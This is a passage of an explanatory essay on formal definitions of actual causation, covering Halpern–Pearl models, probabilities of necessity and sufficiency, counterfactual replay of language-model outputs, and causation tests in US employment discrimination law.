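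Suzy scores only 1/2 for breaking the bottle, because we have to remove Billy's throw before the shattering depends on hers. So the measure reflects how easily the outcome could have happened without her, not how much she did to bring it about. The measure also doesn't transfer directly to the 2015 definition, where frozen variables keep their actual values, so a count of changed variables in $W$ would always be zero.

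Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from *blame*, which takes account of what a person knew. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But as far as each man knew, he had a one-in-ten chance of being responsible, so each has degree of blame 1/10. In legal cases, it may be better to calculate blame from what the person should have known.

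### Different models of the same fire

Under a structural definition, something is a cause only relative to a particular model. This relativity is harmless when a variable is obviously missing. For example, a model with no variable for smoking can't be used to show that smoking caused Sam's cancer. Halpern (2008) notes in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that oxygen can't be a cause of a forest fire if it is only part of the background, though someone studying fires on Mount Everest might want a variable for it.

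It is more worrying when the models agree about which conditions would have produced a fire. Halpern considers adding variables to record *how* the forest burned:

| Added variables | Equation for the fire | Verdict of the 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | lightning or match | The two together are the cause |
| "Lightning only", "match only" and "both" | any of the three | Each is a cause by itself |
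| "Match only" | lightning or "match only" | The lightning is a cause and the match isn't even part of one |

If we add all three variables, we can freeze "lightning only" and "match only" at 0. If we then remove the lightning, "both" also becomes 0 and there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause. The same reasoning shows that the match is a cause. If we add just "match only", we can freeze it at 0 and show that the fire depends on the lightning, but we can't show in the same way that it depends on the match.

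Halpern considers this an advantage, because the choice of variables shows what we care about. If we care only whether lightning caused the fire, we get an answer about the lightning. But an arsonist's lawyer could use the same reasoning to leave the arson out of the model. Halpern's better defence is that people who disagree about a cause are often disagreeing about how to describe the situation, so the definition moves the dispute to the right place. That is true if they disagree about whether Billy's rock hit the bottle, but it is less helpful if they agree about everything that happened and would have happened.

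The example of the hiker and the boulder shows that adding one variable to a model can change what counts as a cause. Structural definitions don't make causation transitive, so they don't have to count the boulder's fall as a cause of the hiker's walking on. If the model contains only the fall, his ducking and his walking on, the fall isn't a cause. But it becomes one if we add a variable for the boulder heading towards him, which is an uncontroversial part of the story. We can then hold that variable at 1 and remove the fall, so he doesn't duck, the boulder hits him and he doesn't walk on.

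Whether the 2015 definition counts someone as a cause can depend on options that nobody took. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given none, half or all of a dose, the definition counts only Julie as a cause, since Bob would have lived if she had given him none. If her only alternative was half a dose, changing her action alone would not have saved him, because Jane's half would have completed the lethal dose. Bob would then have lived only if both actions had changed, so the definition counts Jane as part of the cause.

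Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's causal role should depend on what Julie could have done instead, and it is hard to think of one. He also says the NESS test excludes Jane, but Wright could include her by describing Julie's contribution as "at least half a dose", as he did with the polluters.

### Why some definitions include norms

Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say the antidote didn't cause the survival. But the victim survives if the assassin adds no poison *or* the bodyguard adds the antidote, and both are true. This equation is the same as the one for the forest fire, with different labels. A definition that uses only the equations and the values of the variables must therefore treat the antidote the same way as the match.

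Halpern concluded that causation depends on more than the equations. He ranked complete possible situations by how abnormal they are and accepted a witness only if the situation it describes is no more abnormal than what actually happened. The antidote would matter only if someone poisoned the coffee, which is more abnormal than what happened, so the antidote isn't a cause. Psychologists had already found that when people imagine an outcome being different, they tend to undo something exceptional rather than something routine.

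The result depends on the ranking. One ranking in the 2008 paper places a coffee with only poison and a coffee with only antidote as equally strange. By the paper's own rule, that would make the antidote a cause after all. To avoid this, the ranking has to place poisoning someone as stranger than protecting them, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the equations.

The approach works well for omissions. Suppose a hospital has a hundred doctors, only one of whom is assigned to Billy, and nobody treats him. He would have recovered if any of them had treated him. Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are. Treatment by the assigned doctor is more normal than what happened, and treatment by any other doctor is less normal, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause of Billy's illness. The same kind of ranking would make the gardener's omission a cause, but not the Queen's.

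However, norms can exclude too many witnesses. In another version of the coffee story, a friend of the bodyguard adds poison *because* the antidote is already there, to make the bodyguard look like a hero. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim's survival depends on the antidote, so all the Halpern–Pearl definitions count the antidote as a cause. Halpern excludes this witness because the friend would never have added the poison without the antidote. But in the witness for Suzy's throw, Billy's accurate throw misses an intact bottle for no reason. If we exclude the coffee witness for contradicting the story, we need a reason to keep the witness for Suzy's throw.

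Lewis would object to the whole approach, since he wanted a concept of causation that doesn't single out some causes over others. The antidote is a harder case for him than the Queen, because it isn't clear that the antidote made any difference.

### How much computation it takes

To test one candidate, we may have to consider every set of variables that could be frozen, and twenty other variables give about a million sets. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event was a cause is NP-complete under the 2015 definition. A proposed witness is therefore easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The earlier definitions belong to classes that computer scientists believe are harder, because checking each possible witness requires a further search.

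These are worst cases, and simple models can be much easier. In *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) proposed a definition and an algorithm for it. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if there are fixed limits on the number of direct influences on each variable and on the length of causal paths. On random models with 20 variables and at most three direct influences on each, it typically took less than a second. Their programs for the older definitions reached a ten-second limit on models with more than about 12 variables. A neural network has far more than 20 internal values.

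### The switch

Rival definitions disagree most clearly about a light with two circuits. One position of a switch $S$ turns on circuit $C_1$, the other turns on circuit $C_2$, and either circuit is enough for the light $Y$:

$$C_1 = S, \qquad C_2 = \neg S, \qquad Y = C_1 \vee C_2.$$

The switch is at 1 and the light is on. Most people would say that the switch's position didn't cause this, since the light would have been on anyway. But the 2015 definition lets us hold $C_2$ fixed at 0 and move the switch, and the light then goes out. The definition therefore counts the switch's position as a cause, by the same reasoning that made Suzy's throw a cause.

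Sander Beckers developed a formal version of the NESS test. As Lee and Bareinboim present it, a set of values is sufficient for a variable's value if the variable's own equation yields that value whatever the other variables do. The equations run only from cause to effect, so the length of a flagpole's shadow can't be sufficient for the flagpole's height. This removes one of the main objections to the legal test. An event is a NESS cause if a chain of events connects it to the outcome and each event in the chain is a necessary element of a set sufficient for the next.

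The switch passes this test through $C_1$. In 2018, Beckers and Joost Vennekens proposed a definition that also requires the alternative *not* to lead to the outcome through such a chain. The switch fails this requirement, since its other position would have lit the lamp through $C_2$. Unfortunately, Suzy's throw fails too, because if she hadn't thrown, her rock's absence would have let Billy's rock break the bottle. In 2021, Beckers relaxed the requirement so that the alternative matters only if it leads to the outcome along the same path. This makes Suzy's throw a cause again, but it also makes the switch a cause.

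Lee and Bareinboim try to combine dependence with production, the two relations that Hall distinguished. Their definition lets us change other variables to values they didn't have, but only if changing the candidate cause wouldn't affect those variables. Moving the switch changes both circuits, so we can't hold either of them fixed. The light stays on, and the switch isn't a cause. Billy's throw doesn't depend on Suzy's, so we can remove both throws. The bottle then survives, which makes Suzy's throw a cause.

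The definition also requires a path from cause to outcome on which every intermediate event changes and is itself a cause. The path through Suzy's hit meets this requirement, but the path through Billy's doesn't, because his rock fails to hit whether or not he throws it. The last condition excludes a candidate cause if its alternative would have qualified in the same way.

The drawback is that Lee and Bareinboim treat early preemption as a kind of switch. Assassin B held his fire because A shot. Whether B shoots therefore depends on whether A does, so we can't hold it fixed when we remove A's shot. If B's readiness to shoot is only part of the background, nothing else can serve as a witness, and their account implies that A's shot didn't cause the dictator's death. Even Lewis's 1973 theory handled this case correctly.

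They describe their definition as the first to get the switch, late preemption and overdetermination all right using only a structural model. They set aside theories that need more than the model, such as one by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther that relies on regularities. But we can also get all three right, along with the assassins, by deleting information instead of events. We remove enough information about what happened that the equations no longer determine whether the outcome occurred. We then put the candidate back and check whether the outcome follows no matter which other actual facts we restore.

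If all we know about the rocks is that Suzy threw hers, it follows that the bottle shattered. If we instead start with only Billy's throw and then restore the fact that his rock never hit, it doesn't follow. The test can't be applied to the switch, because the equations guarantee that the light is on no matter how much we forget. A weakness of this method is that it still can't distinguish the antidote case from the match case.

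| Definition | Suzy's throw | The switch | Lightning, when the match was also enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern, 2015 | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens, 2018 | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| Beckers, 2021 | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
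| Deleting information | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |

Other researchers have questioned whether we need structural equations. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, use a logic of actions instead, to handle continuous changes such as the heating of a reactor core. Halpern and Pass keep freezing but drop the equations. On their definition, $A$ is a cause of $B$ if both are true and there is some other truth $C$ such that, if $A$ had been false and $C$ still true, $B$ would have been false. $A$ must also contain nothing superfluous. For Suzy's throw, $C$ is the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit.

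This version works with any account of counterfactuals, including Lewis's possible worlds and accounts that allow backtracking. It also handles causes that the 2015 definition can't express, such as a person's beliefs or the fact that one thing *or* another happened. When $A$, $B$ and $C$ are just lists of variables and their values, it gives the same results as the 2015 definition, so the switch is still a cause.

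Whether an event counts as a cause can depend on which truths we allow as $C$. Suppose we allowed "either Billy threw or the bottle did not shatter", which is true because Billy threw. If he hadn't thrown and this statement had still been true, the bottle would not have shattered, so his throw would count as a cause. Fumerton and Kress used the same logical trick to make a man's blue shirt count as a cause of a fire.

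No definition can separate preemption from a switch if the model leaves out the intermediate steps. If we record only that Suzy threw and that Billy's rock would otherwise have broken the bottle, the equation reduces to "the bottle shatters if she throws or if she doesn't", which is also the equation for the light. Lee and Bareinboim suggest either adding the missing steps or describing the outcome more finely. In their example, Alice and Bob save to the same file on a server that keeps whichever version arrives first, and Alice's does. The but-for test correctly picks out Alice if we ask why the file contains her text, but not if we ask why it isn't empty, because either save would have been enough.

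## Causes in systems that involve chance

The equations for the rocks and the switch involve no chance, so we can work out exactly what follows from changing a variable. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same change can have different results on different runs. Lewis discussed this problem using the example of a bomb, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. You connect the bomb to a Geiger counter beside a radioactive source, so that the bomb will explode if the counter clicks a certain number of times within ten minutes. The counter clicks often enough and the bomb explodes. You caused the explosion, even though the counter might not have clicked often enough to set it off.

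The but-for test still works here, because there would have been no explosion without your wiring. But suppose the bomb was already wired, with a dial that sets how many clicks it needs. You turn the dial from a setting that makes an explosion very unlikely to one that makes it very likely, and the bomb explodes. We can't say that it would not have exploded if you had left the dial alone, or that it would have, because some of the closest worlds where you leave the dial alone contain an explosion and others don't.

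Lewis therefore revised his definition to compare chances. On the revised definition, $e$ causally depends on $c$ if the chance of $e$ would have been much lower without $c$. Turning the dial meets this condition. The revised definition agrees with the original when the chance of $e$ is 1 with $c$ and 0 without it. Lewis also kept the rule that a cause can be linked to its effect by a chain of such dependences.

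However, an event can raise the chance of an outcome without helping to produce it. Suppose Billy hits the bottle nine times in ten and Suzy hits it one time in ten. Both throw, and Suzy hits but Billy misses. Without Billy's throw, the chance of the bottle breaking would have been 10% instead of 91%, so Lewis's definition counts his throw as a cause, even though his rock missed.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

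Judea Pearl instead assumed that hidden factors settle how each case turns out, so there is a definite answer to whether the outcome would have happened anyway. We use probabilities because we can't see those factors. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) set out three quantities. Let $x$ mean that the event occurs and $x'$ that it doesn't, and use $y$ and $y'$ in the same way for the outcome. A subscript marks an intervention, so $y'_{x'}$ means that the outcome would not occur if we prevented the event.

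- The probability of necessity is $PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$, the chance that the outcome would have been absent without the event, given that both in fact occurred.
- The probability of sufficiency is $PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the chance that the event would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is $PNS = P(y_x, y'_{x'})$, the chance that the outcome would occur with the event and would not occur without it.

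If Alice took an aspirin and her headache went away, $PN$ is the probability that she would still have the headache if she hadn't taken it. If Bob took nothing and still has a headache, $PS$ is the probability that an aspirin would have cured it.

Some AI researchers use the same names for other quantities. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define a factor's probability of necessity as the share of cases with the outcome that also have the factor. That share depends on how common the factor is. If we put a hint in nearly every question, nearly every answer will be to a question with a hint, whether or not the hints affect the answers.

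Pearl's quantities are harder to measure, because we never see the same case both with and without the event. Suppose we randomly choose which runs of a model include a hint in the question, and the model gives a certain answer in 80% of runs with the hint and 30% of runs without it. Imagine 100 runs, each with its own hidden factors. Eighty of them would produce the answer with the hint and 30 would produce it without, but we can't tell how many runs are in both groups. At least 10 of the 30 must be among the 80, since only 20 runs are outside the 80, and all 30 might be.

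| | Largest overlap | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears either way | 30 runs | 10 runs |
| Answer appears only with the hint | 50 runs | 70 runs |
| Answer appears only without the hint | 0 runs | 20 runs |
| Answer never appears | 20 runs | 0 runs |
| Probability of necessity | 50/80 = 0.625 | 70/80 = 0.875 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 50/70 ≈ 0.71 | 70/70 = 1 |
| Probability of both | 0.5 | 0.7 |

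So if a run had the hint and gave the answer, the probability that the hint was necessary lies between 0.625 and 0.875. The general rule, when the cause is set by experiment, is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)}\right) \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(y' \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)}\right).$$

More runs would give us more accurate percentages, but they wouldn't bring the bounds closer together. To get a single figure we need an assumption, usually *monotonicity*, which here means that the hint never stops the model from giving the answer. The third row of the table must then be zero, so the probability of necessity is exactly 0.625. Monotonicity is plausible for many hints, but a model might treat a hint as unreliable and move away from the answer it suggests, so it is safer to treat 0.625 as a minimum than as an estimate.

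We can sometimes learn more by combining an experiment with records of what people chose for themselves. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a Mr. A, who died after taking a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. This suggests that the drug is nearly harmless. Among 2,000 people who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 non-users died, which makes the drug look protective.

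The two sets of figures together show that the drug killed Mr. A. According to the experiment, 28 of the 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. Since 28 non-users did die, none of the users would have died without it. The probability of necessity is therefore 1, whereas the experiment alone gives a minimum of only 0.125. Tian and Pearl made up the numbers, and a small change to them would alter the result. If the experimental death rate without the drug had been 15 in 1,000 instead of 14, the bounds would have been 0 and 1, and the court could not have used them to decide whether the drug killed him.

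### Doubling the risk

A civil claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. We can read this as requiring a probability of necessity ($PN$) above one half. The lower bound implies that $PN$ is at least $1 - 1/RR$, where $RR$ is the ratio $P(y \mid x)/P(y \mid x')$, which epidemiologists call the relative risk. On this reading, a relative risk above 2 is enough.

*Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (Laleng and Feeny, 2022) illustrates the reasoning with two groups of 1,000 people. Fifty people in the exposed group have a disease, compared with 25 in the unexposed group. We would expect 25 of the 50 to have become ill anyway, so the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the disease in a patient chosen at random from the 50. If the exposure increased the risk any further, it would more likely than not be the cause.

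Some American courts adopted the rule. According to Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, a California court relied on the Ninth Circuit's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995) and held that statistical evidence of what caused one person's disease is useful to a jury only if it shows a relative risk above 2. The case concerned whether the drug Actos had caused bladder cancer, and the studies met this standard, with risk ratios from 2.54 to 6.97.

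In England, Lady Justice Smith said in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2009) that claimants could prove causation by showing that the exposure had at least doubled the risk. Laleng and Feeny point out that she probably meant *more than* doubled. In the Supreme Court in 2011, Lord Rodger said that courts should not follow her guidance. But the judges expressed different views and didn't need to settle the point, so lawyers went on using the test. In a 2021 case, the Ministry of Defence argued that a man's claim must fail as a matter of law unless his exposure had more than doubled his risk of multiple sclerosis.

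That argument is invalid. A relative risk above 2 shows that the probability of necessity is above one half, but a lower relative risk doesn't show that it is below one half. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, makes the same point. If 40 in 1,000 exposed people fall ill and 25 in 1,000 unexposed people do, the relative risk is 1.6 and the probability of necessity is between 0.375 and 1. It could be as high as 1 because the exposure might have caused all 40 cases while preventing illness in 25 other people.

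The rule can also fail without the implausible assumption that tobacco protects many people from lung cancer. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* describes two exposed people, A and B, who each have an unexposed twin. A dies early in a study, A's twin dies later in it, and B and B's twin survive it. Half of each group died, so the relative risk is 1, yet the exposure brought A's death forward. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later, which is close to Paul's test for events that hasten an outcome. The same paper says that treating the excess share of cases among exposed people as the probability of causation is a common fallacy.

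The other main objection is that these figures describe groups. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, written for American judges, that epidemiology addresses general causation. Laleng and Feeny imagine Donna, a healthy 30-year-old who develops a blood clot in her leg after an eleven-and-a-half-hour flight. Her insurer refuses to pay because her policy excludes clots caused by long flights. One review of the evidence suggests a relative risk of 1.7, which gives a minimum probability of 41% that the flight caused the clot, so the insurer would lose under a strict doubling rule. But Donna has no known risk factors for clots. If most clots in people who haven't flown occur in those with risk factors, the flight is more likely to have caused hers than the average suggests.

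Laleng and Feeny conclude that a doubled risk cannot prove causation on its own, and that a smaller increase need not defeat a claim. They are right to reject doubling as a cut-off. A court that knows little else about the claimant can still sensibly start from the risk figures, as long as it is willing to depart from them when it learns more.

### Replaying a single run

When we remove a hint and run a language model again, the software makes new random choices. From many such runs we might learn that the answer appears 30% of the time without the hint, but not what the original run would have produced without it. Rerunning a model with a change is an intervention, while asking how the same run would have gone with that change is a counterfactual. Pearl assigned the two to separate levels of causal reasoning. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and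 colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for often confusing them.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model writes that its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue, it writes a thank-you to the user for asking instead. The new colour may have caused the difference, or the model might have written something else on a second attempt anyway. If we repeat the original random choices, the model writes that purple is the colour of lavender, so we can attribute the change from sea to lavender to the new colour.

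We can't do this with Lewis's bomb, because there may be no hidden factor that determined when the atoms would decay. Tian and Pearl set quantum processes aside for this reason. A computer's random choices normally come from numbers that its software generates, and the software can use the same numbers twice.

The replay relies on a way of choosing tokens called the Gumbel-max method. At step $t$, the software draws a separate random number $U_t(w)$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. It adds each number to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

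$$w_t = \arg\max_w \left[\log p(w \mid \text{text so far}) + U_t(w)\right].$$

This selects every token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. All the randomness is now in the draws, so the text follows from the input and the draws together. We can then replay a run in three steps:

1. Recover the draws. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step, so they can regenerate the draws exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues start from the text alone. The chosen token must have had the highest total at each step, so they sample sets of draws that meet this condition.
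2. Change the input, or part of the model.
3. Generate the text again with the recovered draws instead of new ones.

Restarting with the same random seed isn't enough, because if the model restarts partway through a text, it uses the generator's first numbers for words in the middle instead of words at the start.

Ravfogel and colleagues used replays to check methods of editing a model, including some meant to change only how it represents gender. The edits also changed unrelated parts of the text. Because the replays used random draws consistent with the original text, the researchers could attribute these side effects to the edits rather than to fresh randomness.

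But the result of the replay depends on how we assume the software chose its tokens. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example in which four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the software divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals of these lengths, draws one number, and reports the interval it falls in. If outcome 2 occurred, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same number gives outcome 3 after the intervention. In the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives outcome 4. Both orders produce the same probabilities, so we could not find out which one the software used by rerunning it.

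Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the intervention made it less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule it out by assuming *counterfactual stability*, which means that a replay can switch from the actual outcome to another only if the intervention multiplied the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the actual outcome's. The Gumbel-max method satisfies this condition. When there are only two possible outcomes, the condition implies monotonicity.

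If the answer in the hint example is a single choice between two tokens, the Gumbel-max method gives 0.625, the bottom of the range. If the model writes a long text first, stability applies to each token but not to the final answer, and the result could be anywhere from 0.625 to 0.875.

If the software chose tokens by the Gumbel-max method, as Chatzi and colleagues' version does, the replay shows what that program would have written. Otherwise the method is a convention. Ravfogel and colleagues defend it partly by its long use in research on human choice. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom and Maddison (2021) prefer whichever mechanism gives the least variable estimates. That is a good reason for a statistician to choose a mechanism, but the mechanism chosen this way may not be the one that produced the text.

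The method has practical difficulties even with the right software. Many systems consider only the most likely tokens at each step, and Chatzi and colleagues warn that stability may then fail. The method also ties each random draw to a position in the text. If the changed input leads the model to add one extra word early on, every later word moves along one position and gets the draw previously used for the word after it. The two texts can then diverge for reasons unrelated to the hint.

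### Probabilistic Causal Impact

A replay without the hint is still a but-for test, so it can miss a cause that had a backup. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) try to solve this with Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), which combines Pearl's probabilities with the freezing used in Halpern's definition of actual cause.

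Their main example is the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks the credit of men who apply for loans and rejects women outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her for being a woman. Neither factor passes the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that she didn't fail a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was the cause and her credit was a preempted backup.

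Now suppose the bank's rules involve chance. It checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. It accepts 5% of men who fail the check and rejects 10% of women who pass. Changing Alice's gender gets her the loan only if the bank checks her credit and accepts her even though she fails, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Changing her credit gets her the loan with a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Pearl's measures therefore rank her credit above her gender.

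To score a factor, PCI runs many trials on a causal model of the bank:

1. Draw values for the random factors.
2. Pick a random set of factors to change, including the one being scored, and a random set of other facts to freeze.
3. Run the model with the chosen factors at their actual values, and again with them changed. Keep the random values and the frozen facts the same both times.
4. Count a success if the outcome occurs in the first run but not in the second.

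The score is the success rate, scaled by how often the method picks that factor. Alice's gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199, which correctly ranks gender above credit. Without freezing, gender scores 0.210 and credit 0.240.

Halpern's definition depends on whether any choice of frozen facts reveals a dependence, while PCI measures how many choices do. PCI can handle larger models because it samples these choices instead of searching them all. In one test with a one-hour limit, the exact search ran out of time at 17 variables, while PCI identified causes correctly 85% of the time with 89 variables. But sampling can miss a cause that only a rare combination of frozen facts would reveal.

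The scores also depend on the analyst's choices. Most of the 0.199 for Alice's credit comes from cases where the bank wouldn't have checked her, so better credit alone could not have helped. Those cases add to the score only because some trials also change her gender. If we count only trials that change one factor, gender's score is about four times credit's. Urbaniak and colleagues sensibly recommend checking whether a ranking survives such changes, but two analysts could still agree on the ranking and report very different degrees of responsibility.

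PCI also requires a complete causal model of the system it explains. Such a model is easy to write for a bank with a few fixed rules. A language model's code is, in a sense, already a complete causal model, but its variables are billions of numbers, none labelled "gender" or "failed the credit check".

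## How the law tests whether a stated reason was the real one

Courts often have to decide whether a manager fired someone for the reason given, though nobody can write down a complete causal model of a manager's mind either. American judges have developed several tests for this in discrimination cases. The main statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and much of the case law is about what "because of" requires.

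### Pretext

Courts still use a three-step procedure from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) describes the steps like this:

1. The employee produces enough evidence to suggest a discriminatory motive, for example that she was qualified for a job and the employer rejected her in suspicious circumstances.
2. The employer states a lawful reason for its decision.
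3. The employee gets a chance to show that this reason was a pretext for discrimination.

In the 1973 case, an aircraft manufacturer refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist. It said the reason was that he had joined a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. Green had joined the protest, so the dispute was about whether that was why the company rejected him. The Supreme Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something equally serious. This comparison is a makeshift but-for test, in which we keep the misconduct the same, change the race, and see what the company does.

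Under *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), an employee has to show both that the employer's stated reason was false and that discrimination was the real reason. Both are required because a false reason can hide a motive other than discrimination. A manager might, for example, invent a complaint about someone's work to make room for a nephew. A jury may infer discrimination from the lie, but it doesn't have to.

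### When both reasons were real

Pretext analysis works best when the employer had only one real reason, but people often act for several. An Ohio school board declined to renew the contract of a teacher, Fred Doyle, saying that he had made obscene gestures at students and had phoned a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress. The Constitution protected only the phone call.

In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court held that Doyle, a teacher, first had to show that his call to a radio station was a motivating factor in the school board's decision not to rehire him. The board could then avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without the call. Without this defense, a teacher whom the board was about to drop anyway could have kept his job by making such a call. This "same decision" test is the but-for test with the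 burden of proof on the defendant.

The Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) applied a similar rule to Title VII. An accounting firm had postponed Ann Hopkins's bid for partnership. Colleagues complained that she was harsh with staff, but some of the criticism was about how a woman should behave, and one partner advised her to dress more femininely and wear make-up. Once Hopkins had shown that her gender played a motivating part, the firm could avoid liability only by proving that it would have made the same decision without considering her gender.

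A decision with two motives can be overdetermined, because a lawful and an unlawful reason may each have been enough to produce it. Justice O'Connor raised this possibility at the oral argument, according to the Supreme Court's transcript. The firm's lawyer compared it to a tie and said that the defendant should win if the trial court could not decide which motive had caused the decision. That answer deals with uncertainty about the employer's motives, but even if we knew exactly what the employer was thinking, the but-for test would count neither motive as a cause in the situation O'Connor described.

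The Justice Department's *Brief For The United States As Amicus Curiae* offers a better answer. It counts an illegal motive as a cause if the motive was sufficient by itself for the decision, or necessary in combination with other motives. This is close to the NESS test. It needs the same qualification, that the motive must actually have operated, because a manager may be prejudiced enough to fire someone without acting on the prejudice.

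Justice Brennan, writing for four of the nine justices in *Price Waterhouse*, also denied that "because of" means but-for causation. He argued that if two forces push an object and either would have moved it alone, it makes no sense to say that neither caused it to move. Yet his rule still let an employer with a sufficient lawful motive escape liability, because the employer would have made the same decision anyway. The lawful reason had to have motivated the employer at the time, so proving that the decision would have been justified was not enough.

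In 1991, Congress amended Title VII so that an employer violates it if a protected characteristic was a "motivating factor" in its decision, even if other factors also motivated it. Judge Grant explains in *McCreight v. AuburnBank* (2024) that the employee need only show that the illegal reason played a part. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision without that reason avoids damages, but it is still liable, and the court can issue an injunction and award legal fees. This resembles Wright's view that when a natural fire merges with one the defendant started, the natural fire affects only the damages.

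### One dismissal under two tests

Suppose a manager fires Dana after she has been late five times, and he also thinks that women should not work in his warehouse. Whether her sex was a cause depends on the test and on what he would have done with other employees:

| The manager's motives | Was her sex a but-for cause? | Was it a motivating factor? | Result under Title VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| He would have fired any late worker, and ignored her sex | No | No | Employer not liable |
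| He would have fired any late worker, but her sex made him a little keener | No | Yes | Liable, but no damages if the employer proves it would have fired her anyway |
| He would have fired a late man, and also a punctual woman, and acted on both motives | No | Yes | Liable, but no damages if the employer proves it would have fired her anyway |
| He would have kept a late man, and also a punctual woman | Yes | Yes | Liable, with damages |
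| He would have kept a late man but fired a punctual woman, and used the lateness as an excuse | Yes | Yes | Liable, with damages |

A manager who ignored Dana's sex and one who thought it reason enough to fire her would both have fired a man for being late, so the but-for test cannot distinguish them. The motivating-factor test can, but it is harder to apply because a court must decide whether her sex "played a part" and the test provides no method for doing so.

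Comparisons with other employees can't reveal every bias. If the manager had also fired punctual women, that would suggest that Dana's sex was enough reason for him to fire her. But if her sex made him only slightly more eager to fire her, he would treat everyone else exactly as an unbiased manager would. To detect that bias, a court would need evidence of what he was thinking, such as an email or a remark. The motivating-factor test also seems to count very small causes, as the NESS test does, although in this case the employer can avoid paying damages for them.

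### Back to but-for causation

The Supreme Court has refused to extend the motivating-factor test to several related statutes. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), it held that an employee who alleges age discrimination has to prove that age was a but-for cause, and that the burden of proof never shifts to the employer. The Court pointed out that Congress amended both Title VII and the age discrimination statute in 1991 but added the motivating-factor rule only to Title VII. If Dana's manager had been prejudiced against older workers instead of women, and would have fired a younger worker who was late just as often, Dana would lose her age discrimination claim.

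The Court took the same approach to retaliation in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), so both tests now apply within Title VII. If a manager fires Dana partly because she is a woman, she can rely on the motivating-factor test. If he fires her partly because she complained about sexism, she has to show that he would have kept her if she had not complained. *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) required but-for causation under section 1981, a civil rights statute that covers racial discrimination in contracts.

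Like Scalia's opinion in *Burrage*, these decisions rely on the ordinary meaning of phrases such as "because of". That is a reasonable way to read a statute, but it doesn't resolve cases of overdetermination, since people who say "because of" seldom have two sufficient causes in mind.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, Justice Gorsuch (2020) used the but-for test to reach a much broader result. Employers had fired two men for being gay and a woman for being transgender. Title VII doesn't mention sexual orientation or transgender status, so the Court had to decide whether the employers had discriminated because of sex.

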